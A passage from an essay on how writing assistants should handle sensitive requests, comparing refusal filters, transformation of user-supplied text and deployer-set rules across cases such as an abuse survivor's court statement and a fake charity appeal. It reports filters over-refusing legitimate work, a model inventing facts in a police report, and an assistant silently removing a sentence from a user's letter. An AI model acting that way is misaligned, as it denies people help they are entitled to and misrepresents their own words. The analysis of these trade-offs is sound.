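| Scene in a novel | Usually helps | Helps | Usually helps | Helps if the publisher allows it |
| Letter to neighbour | Declines if it spots the threat | Helps | Helps | An employer could forbid it |
| Fake appeal | Probably helps | Helps | Probably helps | Helps if the fraudster runs the account |
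| Staff reference | Should help, but may balk | Helps | Helps with the facts supplied | The employer decides |

The court statement is the best argument against ordinary chatbot filters. A filter that blocks medium or high levels of violence could easily stop it, although the only violence it describes has already happened to the person asking for help. Free transformation solves that problem, but a model that softens "he strangled me" to "he became physically aggressive" could damage her case more than a refusal would.

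The detective's report needs the same care. Her notes might read "male, 40s, knife wound, neighbour heard shouting 11 pm". If the software adds that the two men had been arguing, it has invented evidence. Free transformation would let the model turn the notes into sentences and would apply chatbot rules to the added argument. Those rules would probably allow it, since an invented argument is no more offensive than a real one. The company would need a separate rule against adding facts.

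Free transformation divides requests by who supplies the words, which can make it stricter with a harmless request than with a harmful one. The novelist's scene is new text, so the policy gives her no more help than a chatbot would, even though a fictional stabbing threatens nobody. The man with the neighbour's dog gets help with his harmful request without question because he supplies every word himself.

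His letter is hard to judge under any policy. He may mean it as a threat, or he may be warning his neighbour because he nearly ran the dog over. A blanket rule to refuse or accept such sentences would either turn away some considerate neighbours or help some threatening ones. Chatbot rules at least let the model consider the rest of the letter, which might mention a feud or a busy road.

None of the policies reliably stops the fake appeal. Its wording can be identical to a real hospital's appeal, with only the bank details changed. Chatbot rules would catch only a fraudster who explained his plan. Letting the deployer set the rules could make things worse, because a fraudster who opens a business account becomes the administrator and can set any rules he likes. A provider that lets customers decide therefore has to keep some limits of its own, as Microsoft does with protections that administrators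 can't turn off.

Of these requests, the job reference is the one deployers are best placed to decide. The employer has the timesheets and may be sued if the accusation is false. Some employers give only job titles and dates for that reason, and an assistant at such a company could reasonably decline to write more. But the same control would let the company stop its assistant from helping the employee with a grievance against the manager. The deployer of a personal Gmail account is Google, not an employer, so leaving the decision to deployers does not settle what the assistant should do there.

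These six requests make never refusing look better than it is. The policy helps all four honest users, and the man with the veiled threat is the only wrongdoer whom chatbot rules might have stopped. But the list omits the kind of request that the policy handles worst, such as the former husband's "get her to withdraw her statement", in which he asks the software to devise the threat. It also doesn't account for scale. Writing one fake appeal helps a fraudster a little, but an agent that personalised and sent ten thousand would carry out most of the fraud.

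### Warnings and partial help

An assistant that hesitates over a request can still give partial help. Microsoft advises its employees to reword a blocked prompt by replacing brand names and the names of real people with descriptions. That works for a speech in the style of a famous executive, but not for the abuse survivor's statement, which has to name her husband.

A warning would suit the letter about the dog. The assistant could rewrite the letter and add, "Your neighbour may read the last sentence as a threat." If the writer was worried about traffic, he would be glad to know, and could mention the car that nearly hit the dog on Tuesday. The warning would also tell a writer who meant the threat that he had not disguised it well enough, but this is a small drawback because he probably knew how the sentence sounded. A warning would achieve nothing with the fake appeal, because the fraudster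 already knows it is false.

Warnings also stop working if they appear too often, because people learn to click through them. A general warning did not make the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study edit more often. A warning about a specific sentence is more likely to work than a general notice about respectful language, but only if most letters produce no warning.

Partial help can be more useful. The assistant could polish everything in the neighbour's letter except the sentence about the dog, and say that it has left that sentence alone. It could write the detective's report with a gap where her notes don't explain the shouting. For the reference, it could set out the manager's facts and leave out any guess about the employee's general honesty. In each case the user has to be able to see what the assistant left undone. If it silently removed the sentence about the dog, it would edit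 the man's message against his wishes, and a neighbour who really was worried about the road would not know why his warning had failed.

An agent with permission to send can instead save the letter as a draft and ask the man to look at the last sentence, and he can still send it himself.
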